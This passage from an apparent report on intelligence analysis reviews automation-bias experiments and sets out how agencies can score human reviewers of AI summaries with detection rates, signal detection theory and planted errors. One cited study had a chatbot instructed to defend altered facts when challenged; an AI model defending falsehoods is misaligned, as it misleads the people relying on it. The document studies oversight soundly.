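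The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is a more robust finding, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI probably helped, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets attended an American academy and answered in 2025. The cadets were also more doubtful about AI's accuracy. Among civilians, those who agreed that AI is more accurate than people outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 points.

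Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Although it is sensible to listen more to a tested system, the cadets were responding to a claim that had no bearing on accuracy in this experiment, because the researchers randomized the two separately. Analysts might respond the same way to a notice that a tool is "approved for analytic use", even when the summary in front of them is wrong.

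The experiment could not test omission errors, in which someone overlooks something because the AI did not mention it, since participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer.

### Soldiers working from fifty articles

The experiment in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to an analyst's work. Its 29 participants were German soldiers aged 20 to 33, recruited mainly through a master's program in intelligence and security studies. The researchers randomly assigned 14 to use an AI tool called deepCOM and 15 to use an ordinary keyword search in the same interface. deepCOM answered questions directly with references to its sources, shortened each article to between a third and a half of its length, and tagged names, places and dates.

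The scenario was based on a real event in April 2017, when sarin gas killed at least 86 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Western governments said that Syria's air force had dropped it, while Syria, Russia and Iran said that conventional bombs had hit an insurgent store or factory. The United States then fired cruise missiles at a Syrian airfield. Participants had to brief a commander using 50 news articles. About a third were useful, a third mentioned the attack in passing and a third were irrelevant. All 50 contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", so a keyword search could not sort them.

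Participants had 25 minutes to answer 21 questions, citing a source for each answer. They then had five minutes to rate how likely 19 statements were and how confident they felt in each rating. Seven experienced military analysts did the same exercise without the AI or a time limit, taking 3 hours and 49 minutes on average. Their answers became the scoring key.

The AI group scored 18.2 points on the questions and the control group 11.5, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The AI group's likelihood estimates were also somewhat closer to the experts', off by an average of 0.85 steps on a five-step scale against 1.04. But the AI group was no more confident than the control group. Nitzl and colleagues suggest that members of both groups knew they had not had time to read everything. Since confidence did not rise with performance, an agency should not use an analyst's stated confidence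 as a substitute for testing the review.

The gains were clearest on short factual questions, such as who controlled the area and how many people were injured. The researchers found no significant gain on questions about the evidence for a gas release, the rival accounts of how it happened, or other governments' reactions to the American strike. They conclude that the benefit shrinks as information becomes more complex and ambiguous.

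That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Two of the three sets of questions without a significant gain came late in the exercise, when people in both groups were running out of time. The AI group also averaged higher on all three sets, for example 1.7 points against 1.0 on the rival accounts. With only 29 people, a real benefit of that size could easily fail to reach significance. The design also cannot separate the effects of search, summaries and tagging. One of the four authors worked for Aleph Alpha, the company that built the tool.

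Two were trick questions. One asked which other nations took part in the American strike (answer: "none"), and the other asked what pointed to a conventional explosion without a gas release (an acceptable answer: "nothing"). deepCOM's search got both wrong. Nitzl and colleagues explain that the model always found a passage that looked like an answer, even when the articles contained no answer.

They do not report how many participants accepted the wrong answers, the figure an evaluator would most want, but the average scores offer a hint. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Military Intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, includes the whole questionnaire, in which the traps are the fifth and seventeenth questions. The AI group outscored the control group on every question except the nineteenth, so the wrong answers evidently did not pull its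 average below the control group's on either trap. Some participants may still have copied the wrong answers, and the control group may have scored badly on the later trap because many of its members never reached it.

The paper's sample summary happens to illustrate the omission problem. In the original sentence, an air strike on a small rebel-held town released an unidentified gas at about seven on Tuesday morning. The summary keeps the strike, the town's name and the unidentified gas, but omits the time of day and the fact that rebels held the town. The questionnaire asked for both. The AI group still did well on that set of questions, presumably because participants found the facts through the search or in another article. An analyst whose only source on a point was the summary could not recover the missing details.

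### Whether time pressure makes people rely on AI more

The soldiers and the aircraft spotters all worked under time limits, so their results cannot isolate the effect of time pressure. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in harder rounds, but difficulty depended on both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so either could explain the increase.

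Studies disagree about how time pressure affects reliance on automation. According to Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rice and colleagues (2008) found that people relied on automation more when time was short, while Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that they relied on it less. Rosbach and colleagues then tested the question with 28 pathology specialists, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience.

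The specialists estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. They did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each session came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the true value, because a common DNA test needs at least that share of tumor cells. They recorded automation bias when a specialist had been correct alone, the AI was wrong, and the specialist was then wrong with the AI. To measure the AI's pull more finely, they also compared the specialist's initial estimate *I*, the AI's estimate *A* and the final estimate *F*:

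reliance = |*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|)

A score of 0 means the specialist ignored the AI, and 1 means she adopted its number. If she first says 20 percent, sees the AI's estimate of 40 percent and settles on 30 percent, she scores 0.5.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments lost to wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |
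| Average reliance score | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Average error across all images, working alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error across all images, with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The countdown increased reliance on AI advice by a statistically significant amount, but wrong advice did not overturn correct judgments any more often. Mistakes were also larger with the countdown. This evidence is weaker, because it comes from 19 cases with the countdown and 19 without, and the sizes varied widely, so the difference could be due to chance.

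The AI reduced the average error, but across both conditions the specialists changed 38 correct judgments to wrong ones on bad advice and corrected 29 wrong ones on good advice. A tool can bring estimates closer to the truth on average and still move more of them to the wrong side of a decision threshold than to the right side. Intelligence analysis has such thresholds too, for example between "unlikely" and "likely".

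Nobody in the study made the second round of estimates without AI, which weakens all of these counts. Some of the 38 reversals, for example, may be ordinary inconsistency on a task where pathologists often disagree. The 7 percent rate (38 of 560) also has the denominator problem described above, because it includes images on which the AI was right.

Part of the disagreement about time pressure may come from what researchers measure. If Rosbach and colleagues had recorded only whether a judgment crossed the 25 percent line, they would have reported no effect, but their reliance score captured smaller changes. Similarly, an analyst under time pressure might keep the word "likely" but move from the bottom of its probability range to the top, and a test that scored only the word would not detect the change.

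The effect of time pressure also depends on which stage of the work is shortened. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, reports that Cao and colleagues (2023) separately varied how long people could study a problem before seeing the AI's answer and how long they had to decide afterward. Having less time to decide made people more likely to follow the AI, while having more time to study the problem first encouraged them to trust their own judgment. On tasks that needed more reasoning, such as spatial puzzles, people resisted the AI better even when hurried. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) similarly found that people used extra time to move away from the AI's suggestion.

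Another possibility is that hurried people do whatever is quickest. Time pressure should then make people ignore the machine's advice when they can form their own view at a glance and weighing the advice would take longer, but accept the advice when that takes seconds and forming their own view would take hours. If so, the findings of Rice and colleagues and of Rieger and Manzey could both be right for the tasks they studied. This explanation is a conjecture, and Rosbach and colleagues say only that the effect may depend on the task or its context.

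By that reasoning, time pressure is likely to be a particular problem when analysts review summaries. In the border example, reading all 30 reports takes two hours, while reading the summary takes about a minute. An analyst with half an hour left can finish comfortably only by trusting the summary. An agency should therefore expect deadlines to increase reliance on summaries unless its own tests show otherwise. Those tests should use realistic deadlines, because a ten-second countdown doesn't reproduce the pressure of a queue of drafts due by five o'clock. Rosbach and colleagues make the same point about pathology, where the pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting.

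### Expertise and prior belief

Experience offers some protection against over-reliance. In the pathology experiment, specialists with more years in the field relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. Rosbach and colleagues note that this could also lead experienced people to ignore good advice.

Other medical studies suggest that experience can offer only limited protection against wrong advice. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI that proposed a standard risk category. When the AI proposed the wrong category, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced.

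Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than experienced ones to make commission errors, in which they accepted a category that was too high, but omission errors were about equally common at every level of experience. According to Romeo and Conti, Matzen and colleagues (2024) also found that people had more trouble noticing an AI's missed targets than its false alarms. Both results concern images, where the missed item was at least on the screen, whereas a report left out of a summary is not.

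People may also follow a machine selectively. In another study that Romeo and Conti review, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked participants to make employment decisions about teachers with the help of an algorithm's scores. Participants were more inclined to end the contracts of low-scoring teachers if they had Moroccan-sounding names than if they were Dutch teachers with similar scores. The researchers found no general automation bias and concluded that people followed the advice when it matched a stereotype.

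In an intelligence agency, a reviewer's detection rate could depend on whether an error fits what she already expects. An analyst who expects a border deployment to be an exercise may accept a faulty summary that agrees, but might have scrutinized an equally faulty one that predicted an attack. A test that used only surprising errors would make such a reviewer look more careful than she is.

### What people do with text from a language model

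Most of the evidence so far concerns pictures or short recommendations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of people using language models to complete tasks. It focuses mainly on systems that an organization offers as a source of information on its behalf, such as a medical assistant or an employer's knowledge tool. A CIA summary tool fits that description reasonably well, since analysts get it from their employer and use it to finish a task rather than to evaluate it.

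Blanchard and colleagues distinguish skepticism, verification and reliance, which studies often merge. Skepticism is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, which may not reveal the error. Reliance is letting the answer affect the decision. In the border case, an analyst could sense that "consistently" is too strong but sign anyway for lack of time. She could check all six citations, find them sound and never learn of the quartermaster's report. Or she could find the report and still leave the judgment unchanged. She would have relied on the faulty summary in all three cases, but each would call for different help.

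Nearly all the studies in the review measure reliance, and few measure skepticism or verification directly. A figure such as the cadets' 8.3 percent therefore shows that some people accepted bad advice, but not whether they noticed anything wrong. Some researchers have started to study what people do between receiving advice and deciding whether to accept it, for example by analyzing the activity logs of 77 people working with a language model.

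The largest gap between a model's performance and its users' comes from a medical study. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the public ten clinical scenarios. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever resources they normally would. Working alone, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases. Blanchard and colleagues report that people working with the models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than the control group.

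The participants were laypeople using models that are now old, and analysts should be much better at knowing what to ask. Even so, the study shows that an agency cannot assume a tool and a human reviewer together will do at least as well as the tool's benchmark score, because adding a person can also make results worse.

Users' opinions of a tool are also a poor guide to whether it improves their accuracy. In an experiment on choosing a car, Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) found that participants enjoyed searching with a language model more than with a conventional search engine, even when their decisions were less accurate. The German soldiers rated automatic summaries the most useful of deepCOM's three functions, at 4.2 out of 5, although the experiment could not show whether the summaries had improved anyone's answers.

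### How far the results apply to analysts

Image tasks provide reasonable evidence that people sometimes give up a correct judgment because a machine disagrees, but they are a poor way to estimate how often analysts will do so. Several differences between image tasks and summary review suggest that the aircraft figures are too low for summary review.

One difference is the effort that checking takes. A cadet could compare a wing with the guide in seconds, while an analyst has to open the underlying reports and decide which source to believe. A review by Lyell and Coiera, as summarized by Romeo and Conti, found that people are more likely to trust automation too much when its output is harder to verify.

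The aircraft advice was also wrong about half the time, which gives an attentive person reason to become suspicious, though participants received no feedback on it during the main rounds. Kahn and colleagues note that Lyell and Coiera found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A summary tool that is right 97% of the time may be far more useful than the aircraft adviser but leave its users less prepared for its errors.

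The experiments with cadets and pathologists also had people form their own view before seeing the advice. Analysts who begin with a summary have no earlier view to defend. Romeo and Conti report that Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw an AI's suggestion before making up their own minds were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

Other differences could make analysts do better. They know their subject, they can return to a document or call a colleague, and their names go on the product. Cadets earning a small amount of course credit and soldiers hoping to win a voucher had little at stake. Still, being responsible for the product might not make analysts check much more carefully. Kupfer and colleagues (2023), also in Romeo and Conti's review, found that emphasizing people's responsibility had no significant effect on how thoroughly they checked an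 AI's recommendations about job applicants.

Cadets are a better stand-in for junior officers making a quick identification than for analysts. The German soldiers are the closest match to analysts in these experiments, because they read conflicting reports, cited sources and judged likelihoods against a deadline. But most of them were students, all of them worked on the same scenario, and only 14 had the AI. The pathologists and radiologists did not read intelligence, but like senior reviewers, and unlike the younger participants, they have spent years making judgments that other people act on.

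An agency can reuse the designs of these experiments with more confidence than their percentages. If its reviewers accept 15 percent of faulty summaries, that would not show they are better than the civilians at 18 percent or worse than the cadets at 8 percent, because neither group had to find a report they hadn't been shown.

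## Scoring reviewers by errors caught and correct work left alone

Detection rates from cadets and pathologists do not apply to analysts, so an agency has to calculate the rates for its own reviewers. To do this, it needs a set of AI summaries with known errors, usually planted by the testers, and a record of what each reviewer did with each summary.

### Four possible outcomes

A summary either contains a material error or does not, and the reviewer either accepts it or objects by changing or rejecting it. Every review therefore has one of four outcomes:

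| | Summary contains a material error | Summary is correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer objects** | Error caught | False alarm |
| **Reviewer accepts** | Error missed | Correct work left alone |

The detection rate is the number of errors caught divided by the number of faulty summaries (the left column). The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of correct summaries (the right column). The approval rate is the number of summaries accepted (the bottom row) divided by the total number of summaries, so it counts missed errors together with correct work left alone.

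Suppose two reviewers each check the same 1,000 summaries, 50 of which contain a material error. The table compares them with a perfect reviewer and with someone who approves everything without reading it.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Perfect reviewer | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 50 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| Correct summaries wrongly changed, of 950 | 19 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
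| Approval rate | 97.1% | 94.1% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Detection rate | 20% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of decisions that were right | 94.1% | 97.1% | 100% | 95.0% |

Reviewer A lets 40 faulty summaries through and Reviewer B lets 10 through, yet A has the higher approval rate. The perfect reviewer's rate falls between theirs. Someone who rejected 50 summaries at random would approve 95 percent, the same as the perfect reviewer, but would catch only two or three errors, by luck. A high approval rate therefore doesn't show whether someone reviews well, and neither does a rate that matches the tool's accuracy.

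If *p* is the share of summaries with a material error, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

approval rate = 1 − [*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*]

An agency that knows only the approval rate cannot solve this equation for both *D* and *F*. Reviewer A's 29 objections could have caught anywhere from 0 to 29 of the 50 errors, a detection rate of 0 to 58 percent.

The share of right decisions, in the bottom row, is misleading too. The person who approves everything without reading it is right 95 percent of the time and scores higher than A, who caught ten errors. In *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, a chapter written for the US intelligence agencies, McClelland (2011) warns against this measure because it depends heavily on how often the thing being looked for occurs. He gives the example of a drug test that detects 95 percent of users and wrongly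 flags 5 percent of everyone else. If 2 percent of a company's 1,000 employees use drugs, the test flags 68 people, only 19 of whom are users.

The same effect can make a good reviewer look fussy. Of B's 59 objections, 40 were justified, or 68 percent. If the tool improved until only 10 summaries in 1,000 contained an error, B, with the same skill, would catch 8 and wrongly change about 20, so fewer than a third of B's objections would be justified. A manager who judged B by that share would wrongly blame B for a drop caused by the tool's improvement.

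### Separating skill from willingness to object

A reviewer can raise the detection rate simply by objecting more often. Researchers use signal detection theory to tell whether a reviewer has become better at spotting errors or only more willing to object. The theory grew out of wartime work on picking out aircraft on radar, and in 2011 the National Academies listed it among the methods that US intelligence agencies had neglected.

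The theory assumes that each summary leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Faulty summaries cause more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap, because some errors read smoothly and some correct statements look odd. The reviewer objects when suspicion passes a threshold. Two numbers describe the result:

*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½[*z*(detection rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

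The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50 percent, 0.842 for 80 percent, −0.842 for 20 percent and −2.054 for 2 percent.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| *d′* | −0.842 + 2.054 = 1.21 | 0.842 + 2.054 = 2.90 |
| *c* | ½(0.842 + 2.054) = 1.45 | ½(−0.842 + 2.054) = 0.61 |

Sensitivity, *d′*, measures skill. It is the distance between the average suspicion that faulty summaries cause and the average that correct ones cause. A reviewer who objects to both equally often scores 0, however often that is. The criterion, *c*, measures willingness to object. It is 0 when the reviewer misses faulty summaries at the same rate as they wrongly change correct ones. A positive value means the reviewer leans toward accepting, and a negative value means they lean toward objecting.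 (Some papers reverse the sign, so it is worth checking before comparing results.)

A and B object to correct summaries equally often, so A's threshold for objecting, measured from a typical correct summary, is no higher than B's. A's criterion is higher because *c* is measured from the midpoint between correct and incorrect summaries, and the two groups are closer together for A. If A became more willing to object, with no gain in skill, until *c* fell to B's 0.61, A would catch 25 errors and wrongly change about 107 correct summaries. To catch 40 errors, as B does, A would have to wrongly change about 338. A therefore needs more time, better access to the reports or more knowledge of the subject, rather than encouragement to object.

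Reviewer C also catches only 10 of the 50 errors but never changes a correct summary. A false-alarm rate of zero has no *z* value, so testers commonly add one half to the count of false alarms and one to the number of correct summaries, and adjust the detection counts in the same way. C's *d′* is then about 2.46 and *c* about 2.05. C has the same detection rate as A but is much closer to B in skill. C probably notices many errors without speaking up, so encouragement might help a good deal. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because C's *d′* depends heavily on the correction for zero.

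Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using signal detection theory for human oversight of AI generally. They argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, and that features of the task, the system and the person can affect both sensitivity (*d′*) and willingness to report, so a low *d′* is not always the reviewer's fault. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as signal detection, point out that people can notice or interpret relevant information only if it is available.

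A reviewer's score can also reflect the work of a second AI. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) gave a current commercial model the source material and drafts containing errors, and it corrected every error in all 15 runs. (They work for an institute that is developing a commercial test of AI skills.) A reviewer who pasted the summary and the reports into a second AI might do very well on the test without reading either. If agencies allow such tools, they should first run the tool alone on the same test. If the tool catches 60 percent of errors and a reviewer using it catches 80 percent, the reviewer has caught at most half of what the tool missed, assuming they kept everything it found.

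### What moves the criterion, and where it should be

The way an AI presents its advice can change people's criterion without changing their accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people in Britain to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some got recommendations from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, with or without an explanation, and some got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present, with criteria 0.19 to 0.34 lower than those of people working alone. The group that got only the tools showed no significant shift.

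People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no detectable effect on the criterion. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but a study of lay participants doing word puzzles cannot establish that. The task also differs from review because participants were looking for a theme, not for the AI's mistakes. Still, the study shows why an agency comparing two summary tools should calculate *c* as well as accuracy.

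Past failures may move the criterion as well. In 1987 an Iraqi jet's missiles killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark, whose crew had tracked the jet without treating it as hostile. McClelland suggests that this made other commanders in the Persian Gulf more inclined to see a threat, and the Vincennes disaster followed a year later. The order of events doesn't prove the connection, but experiments have repeatedly shown that people change their criterion when the consequences of either kind of mistake change. An agency that reprimands a reviewer for missing an error should therefore expect more objections, and should check *d′* before crediting the reviewer with better judgment.

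The best criterion depends on how rare errors are and how much each type of mistake costs. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula. If correct decisions carry no separate reward and missing an error costs *K* times as much as a false alarm, it reduces in this example to

best *c* = ln(19 / *K*) / *d′*

where 19 is the number of correct summaries for each faulty one (950 / 50) and ln is the natural logarithm. If a miss cost no more than a false alarm, A's best criterion would be 2.43, which amounts to approving nearly everything. If a miss cost 19 times as much, the best criterion would be 0 for any reviewer. At that setting A would catch about 36 errors and wrongly change 259 correct summaries, while B would catch 46 and wrongly change 70.

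A reviewer who usually accepts the AI's work is not necessarily careless. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models how people take advice, finds that leaning toward acceptance improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person. But accuracy counts every mistake equally, and in intelligence a missed warning could do far more harm than an hour spent on a needless correction. The agency has to estimate the harm from each kind of mistake before it can call a reviewer too trusting or too suspicious.

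### When some errors matter more than others

All 50 errors in the example are material, but some may be more harmful than others. Suppose 10 are grave, meaning they would have led an official to the wrong decision, and the other 40 would only have changed a stated confidence level. Reviewer A might be a regional specialist who starts with the human-source reporting and finds missing warnings. Reviewer B might be someone who checks citations meticulously.

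| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Grave errors caught, of 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Lesser errors caught, of 40 | 1 | 38 |
| Detection rate, counting every error once | 20% | 80% |
| Detection rate, counting each grave error ten times | 65% | 41% |

The weighted rate is the total weight of errors caught divided by the total weight of all errors. For A this is (9 × 10 + 1) / (10 × 10 + 40), or 91 / 140. This weighting puts A ahead, as would any that counts one grave error as more than about 5.3 lesser ones. An agency should settle the weights before it sees anyone's scores, since a small change could decide who passes. False alarms may need weights too, because deleting a correct warning does more harm than rewording a correct date.

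A single weighted score still does not show that B misses eight in ten grave errors. Peh and colleagues avoid this problem in their test by capping the score after a serious failure, so that good work elsewhere cannot make up for it. An agency could also set a minimum detection rate for each class of error. A and B would probably both fail, but they would work well as a pair. If they reviewed the same summaries independently, together they would catch at least 47 of the 50 errors and raise up to 38 false alarms.

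### Scoring claim by claim

A summary usually makes several claims, so a reviewer scored on the whole text can get credit for the wrong change. Suppose a summary of the border reports makes 11 claims. Ten are correct, one wrongly treats two reports as independent, and the summary also omits the quartermaster. A reviewer rewords a correct sentence about the assembly areas and approves the rest. If the test records only whether the reviewer changed a faulty summary, this counts as a catch. Scoring each error and each correct claim separately shows that the reviewer missed both errors and changed one of the ten correct claims.

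Peh and colleagues score checking tasks with a detection rate, based on the unsupported statements the person corrects, and a false-alarm rate, based on the true statements the person changes. They note that a test that counted only errors caught would reward suspicion. They suggest placing true but surprising statements beside the errors, which would expose analysts who rewrite every draft from memory.

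Reviewers can be scored on single words. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) calculated *d′* from the words readers marked as biased, scored against experts' markings. Readers who had seen highlighted examples of biased language scored 0.25 higher than a control group. A single score for each article could easily have missed this modest gain. Intelligence summaries are better scored by claim than by word, because a word such as "consistently" is right or wrong only as part of a claim about the reports.

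Omissions need their own entries in the answer key because they leave no sentence to mark. Before the test, testers can list the points that any adequate summary of the reports must include. Each point missing from the AI's text counts as an error, which the reviewer catches by adding the point. Testers should also list a few reports that the summary was right to leave out, so that adding one of those counts as a false alarm.

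Rates for individual claims differ from rates for whole summaries. A reviewer who wrongly changes 2 percent of correct claims would, if those mistakes were independent, alter at least one claim in about 18 percent of correct ten-claim summaries (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Testing a reviewer on 120 claims from ten summaries also provides less evidence than testing them on 120 claims from separate summaries, because someone who never opened the reports for one summary is likely to miss every error that depends on them. The margin of error should therefore reflect the number of summaries. The agency still needs the score for whole summaries, because a product with two material errors is still wrong after the reviewer has fixed one.

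### When nobody knows the right answer

One objection is that intelligence questions seldom have known answers to score reviewers against. When the official asks about the two brigades, nobody in the building knows whether an attack is coming. The National Research Council's *Learning and Evaluation* (2011) lists further obstacles to judging the agencies' record. Secrecy limits how openly they can examine their own work, and their predictions can change the outcome. For example, a sound prediction of an attack looks like a false alarm if the official publicly warns the other government and the brigades go home.

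But a reviewer of AI summaries must judge both whether the summary faithfully represents the 30 reports and whether the army will attack. Testers can answer the first question the same day by reading the reports, without waiting to see what the army does. The summary was unfaithful when it said that reporting "consistently" pointed to an exercise, and it would still be unfaithful if the army went home on schedule. Conversely, if the quartermaster had invented his report, a summary that gave it full weight could be faithful and still mislead the official.

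Scoring by outcomes alone would get both cases wrong. When the brigades left, the analyst who never learned of the quartermaster would look right, and the one who restored the quartermaster's report and lowered the confidence level would look alarmist. An agency should therefore test reviewers on fidelity to sources and keep a separate record of whether the assessments came true. Peh and colleagues follow the same principle. Their materials contain every fact the task requires, and markers judge the work against those materials.

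Fidelity still requires some judgment. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that some oversight requirements are hard to test because there is no clear truth to test against. Their example is fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. Fidelity is easier to test, but testers still have to decide in advance which caveats a summary must keep and when a contrary report is important enough to mention. At least three experts should label the errors separately, because single raters agreed poorly in the study by Marcoci and colleagues. Items the experts cannot agree on should not count toward anyone's score.

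Officials ultimately care about what happens in the world, so the record of outcomes is worth keeping even though it is slow and incomplete. McClelland argues that it would take analysts almost no effort, since they would only state a probability or a definite prediction for researchers to score later. The main obstacle he found was vague language. Recent unclassified National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' most authoritative joint assessments, relied heavily on words such as "could", which make a prediction impossible to prove wrong.

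McClelland also cites Dutch weather forecasters whose probability forecasts improved markedly in the year after they received their scores, although experience may account for some of the gain. Intelligence outcomes take much longer to arrive. They also depend on collectors, the model, the analyst and everyone else in the chain, so they are weak evidence about any one reviewer.

### Why stated trust is a poor substitute

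In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) conclude that trust ratings do not reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately, meaning that they accept its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Trust is a general attitude toward a system, whereas appropriate reliance depends on telling one case from another. A person may trust a tool mainly because it tends to agree with them, or distrust it and use it anyway because the deadline leaves no choice. Asking reviewers how far they trust the tool would therefore not replace scoring their decisions, though it would take much less work.

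Reviewers A and B could both reasonably rate their trust at six out of seven, since 95 percent of the summaries are correct. Their ratings would not show that one of them catches four times as many errors as the other.

Some behavioral measures share this weakness. Eight of the 22 studies reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their answer after seeing its advice. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right. The agreement rate is essentially the approval rate, and Horowitz and Kahn's 23 percent for aircraft identification is an example of the answer-change rate. The rates at which people accepted wrong advice (reported in 13 studies) and rejected correct advice (reported in eight) were more useful. In a review queue, the first corresponds to one minus the detection rate and the second to the false-alarm rate.

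Researchers have not settled on a definition of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis describe three approaches, which they call traditional, appropriateness and dominance. They differ most clearly when the person and the AI start out with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it:

| Approach | Studies using it | What it compares | How it classifies this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 10 | The AI's advice and the final decision | Over-reliance |
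| Appropriateness | 10 | Also the person's first judgment, but only where it differed from the AI's | Leaves it out |
| Dominance | 2 | Also the person's first judgment, in every case | Harmful reliance |

The four-cell table belongs to the traditional approach, whose critics object that it cannot separate people who followed the AI from people who would have made the same mistake alone. Separating them requires recording each person's own judgment before they see the AI's output. The distinction is very important for deciding whether the AI caused the error, but less so for deciding whether a sign-off works, because the faulty assessment reaches the official either way.

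The review gives little guidance on what scores to expect from professionals, since 20 of the 22 studies used novices and seven simulated the AI. It also found that few studies tracked how people's reliance develops over time. An analyst who has used a tool daily for a year may review quite differently from one in the first week, so an agency should recalculate these rates as its reviewers gain experience.

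## Planting known errors in the review queue

Testers can plant errors in the ordinary review queue and record which ones the reviewers find. An agency can't score reviewers only on the faulty summaries its AI tool happens to produce, because nobody hears about the errors that every reviewer missed.

### How to plant an error

The test has six steps:

1. Choose a real summary, check it against its sources and correct any genuine errors.
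2. Save the checked version and make one change to a copy.
3. Give the copy and the sources to a second person who knows the subject. Tell them there is an error but not where it is, and ask what it would change.
4. Put the copy in a reviewer's queue, with the same format, deadline and access to reports as any other summary.
5. Record whether the reviewer approves, changes or returns it, and exactly what they change.
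6. Withdraw the copy as soon as the reviewer has decided, tell them it was a test, and put the checked version in its place.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, follows a similar order. Testers establish the answer independently, keep a verified reference and introduce one known change. They also record the time and what the reviewer could access, because a miss is hard to interpret without those details.

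The second person confirms that the error is material and that a reviewer could find it. If they can't find it with plenty of time, the testers should discard it. If they find it but can't name a judgment, confidence level or decision that it would change, it is too trivial to count. The testers should also record how long the second person takes to find the error. An analyst who handles 40 summaries in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, so missing an error that takes 40 minutes to find reflects the workload more than the analyst.

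People should confirm the planted errors. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (2026), Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues at RAND had AI systems sort claims about policy reports into six categories of truthfulness. The systems were right only 48 to 54 percent of the time. They also struggled to write complex claims for the test, and the researchers had to correct much of their output. These were baseline systems, and better ones would probably score higher, but the result is a reason not to let a model approve planted errors on its own.

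Testers should put some of the checked summaries into the queue unaltered, because they can score a false alarm only on a summary they know is correct. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that used one clean copy of each scientific paper and three altered ones. The researchers spread 12 errors across the three altered copies, because a paper with all 12 would not have looked like a typical paper. Intelligence summaries are much shorter than papers, so one error in each altered summary is enough.

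If a tool can answer questions, a reviewer may ask it about a planted error. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 77 people worked with a chatbot that gave them false information. For one task it summarized a 700-word science article with 11 altered facts, and the researchers instructed it to stand by them if challenged. An agency should not tell a working intelligence tool to defend a falsehood, but it can let the tool answer normally and record the reviewer's question as a form of checking.

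### Six errors worth planting

Planted errors should resemble the mistakes the tool makes. The table gives an invented example of each of six types of error, and most of the examples come from the border case.

| Error | Faithful sentence | Altered sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Altered fact | Commanders have cancelled leave for the two weeks after the exercise ends. | Commanders have cancelled leave for the two weeks before the exercise ends. |
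| Dropped dissent | Most reporting points to an exercise, but one human source says the brigades have drawn live ammunition. | Reporting points to an exercise. |
| Raised confidence | A source with indirect access says the general may have extended the deployment. | The general has extended the deployment. |
| Wrong attribution | The defense ministry says the brigades will go home on May 20. | Intercepted calls indicate that the brigades will go home on May 20. |
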